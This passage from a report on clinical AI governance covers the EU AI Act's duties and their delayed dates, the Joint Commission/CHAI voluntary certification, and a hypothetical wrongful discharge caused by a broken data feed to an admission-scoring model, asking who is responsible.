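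Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, document their systems, test their accuracy and build in automatic logs. They must keep monitoring the systems after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them.

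Hospitals that deploy such a system must follow its instructions for use and assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. They must monitor how it works, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and tell patients that they are using it to help make decisions about them. If they suspect it poses a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents. A hospital that controls the input data must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, so it would bear some responsibility for a broken feed of oxygen readings.

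The Act names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it. The experiment with physicians who had AI training suggests that awareness alone is weak protection. The reporting duty covers serious incidents, which involve harm such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, so a model could lose accuracy for months without triggering a report. The Act also does not expressly require a triage tool's logs to record whether the nurse looked at the score.

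The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new dates apply only if the amendment is formally adopted, so hospitals need to check them in the current text of the Act.

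### Voluntary guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, could in principle make monitoring a condition of accreditation, but so far it has chosen voluntary measures. In September 2025, it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, the reporting of safety events, and the assessment of risk and bias. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe it as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

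In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a certification, also voluntary. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists monitoring and validation among the areas the certification covers. CHAI released governance playbooks at the same time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

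The certification applies to the organisation and does not approve any product or, as the law firm Hooper Lundy points out, any particular use. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). Certification is some evidence that a hospital has a committee, training and a monitoring process, but not that its admission model is accurate or that anyone would notice within a week if it stopped being accurate.

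The draft of CHAI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) was meant for everyone from developers to patients, but it left future versions to clarify who is responsible for each action.

### Who is responsible for one admission score

Suppose a US hospital gets an admission model from its patient-record company to help bed managers request beds early. The hospital tests the model and finds it accurate enough. A year later, a manager adds the scores to the main tracking board, where doctors can see them. Then a software update stops oxygen readings from reaching the model. It gives a woman with pneumonia a score of 0.15, instead of the 0.6 she would have received with her oxygen readings included. Her doctor, who was unsure whether to admit her, sees the score and sends her home. She returns two days later in septic shock.

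The vendor can reply that it sold a planning tool and never recommended it for discharge decisions. The FDA looks mainly at the maker's intended use, so the product may never have counted as a medical device. If HTI-1's disclosure requirements still applied, the vendor had to describe the model's intended use and limits but did not have to monitor this hospital's data feed. Its contract might also limit what it would have to pay. The vendor's position would be weaker if it knew that customers showed the scores to doctors, or if its own update broke the feed.

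The hospital had the best chance of preventing the failure, because it controlled the tracking board and could have checked the feed. But several groups there may each have thought that another was responsible. In the 2024 survey, 74 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four groups. Only 41 per cent included IT staff, who may be the first to know about an update. Shared responsibility can bring in more expertise, but here the committee might have approved the model for bed planning without ever hearing about the new display, and the IT staff might not have known that doctors were using the scores.

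The doctor remains responsible for the decision to discharge. In a malpractice case, the court would mainly ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have sent this patient home, and a low score would be a poor excuse if her oxygen level was visibly low. But the doctor could not have known from the score that the model never received the oxygen reading. Holding only the doctor responsible would leave the data feed broken for the next patient.

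The result could be different in the EU once the high-risk duties apply. If the new display turned a planning tool into a triage system, the hospital could become its provider and have to manage its risks, test it for that use and monitor it. If regulators decided that advice on discharge was not triage, the hospital might avoid those duties unless the tool counted as a medical device. The high-risk listing most clearly covers tools that help decide who is seen first, although a wrong score can do more harm when a doctor is deciding who goes home.

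A US hospital can settle much of this before launch without waiting for a law. Its contract can require the vendor to report every change to the model or its inputs, and state who must test the data feed afterwards. The hospital can also name one person who must approve showing the score on a new screen or to a new group of users, and treat each as a new use that needs its own test. In the example, that person would have had to ask, before any doctor saw the score, whether it was safe to use for discharge decisions.
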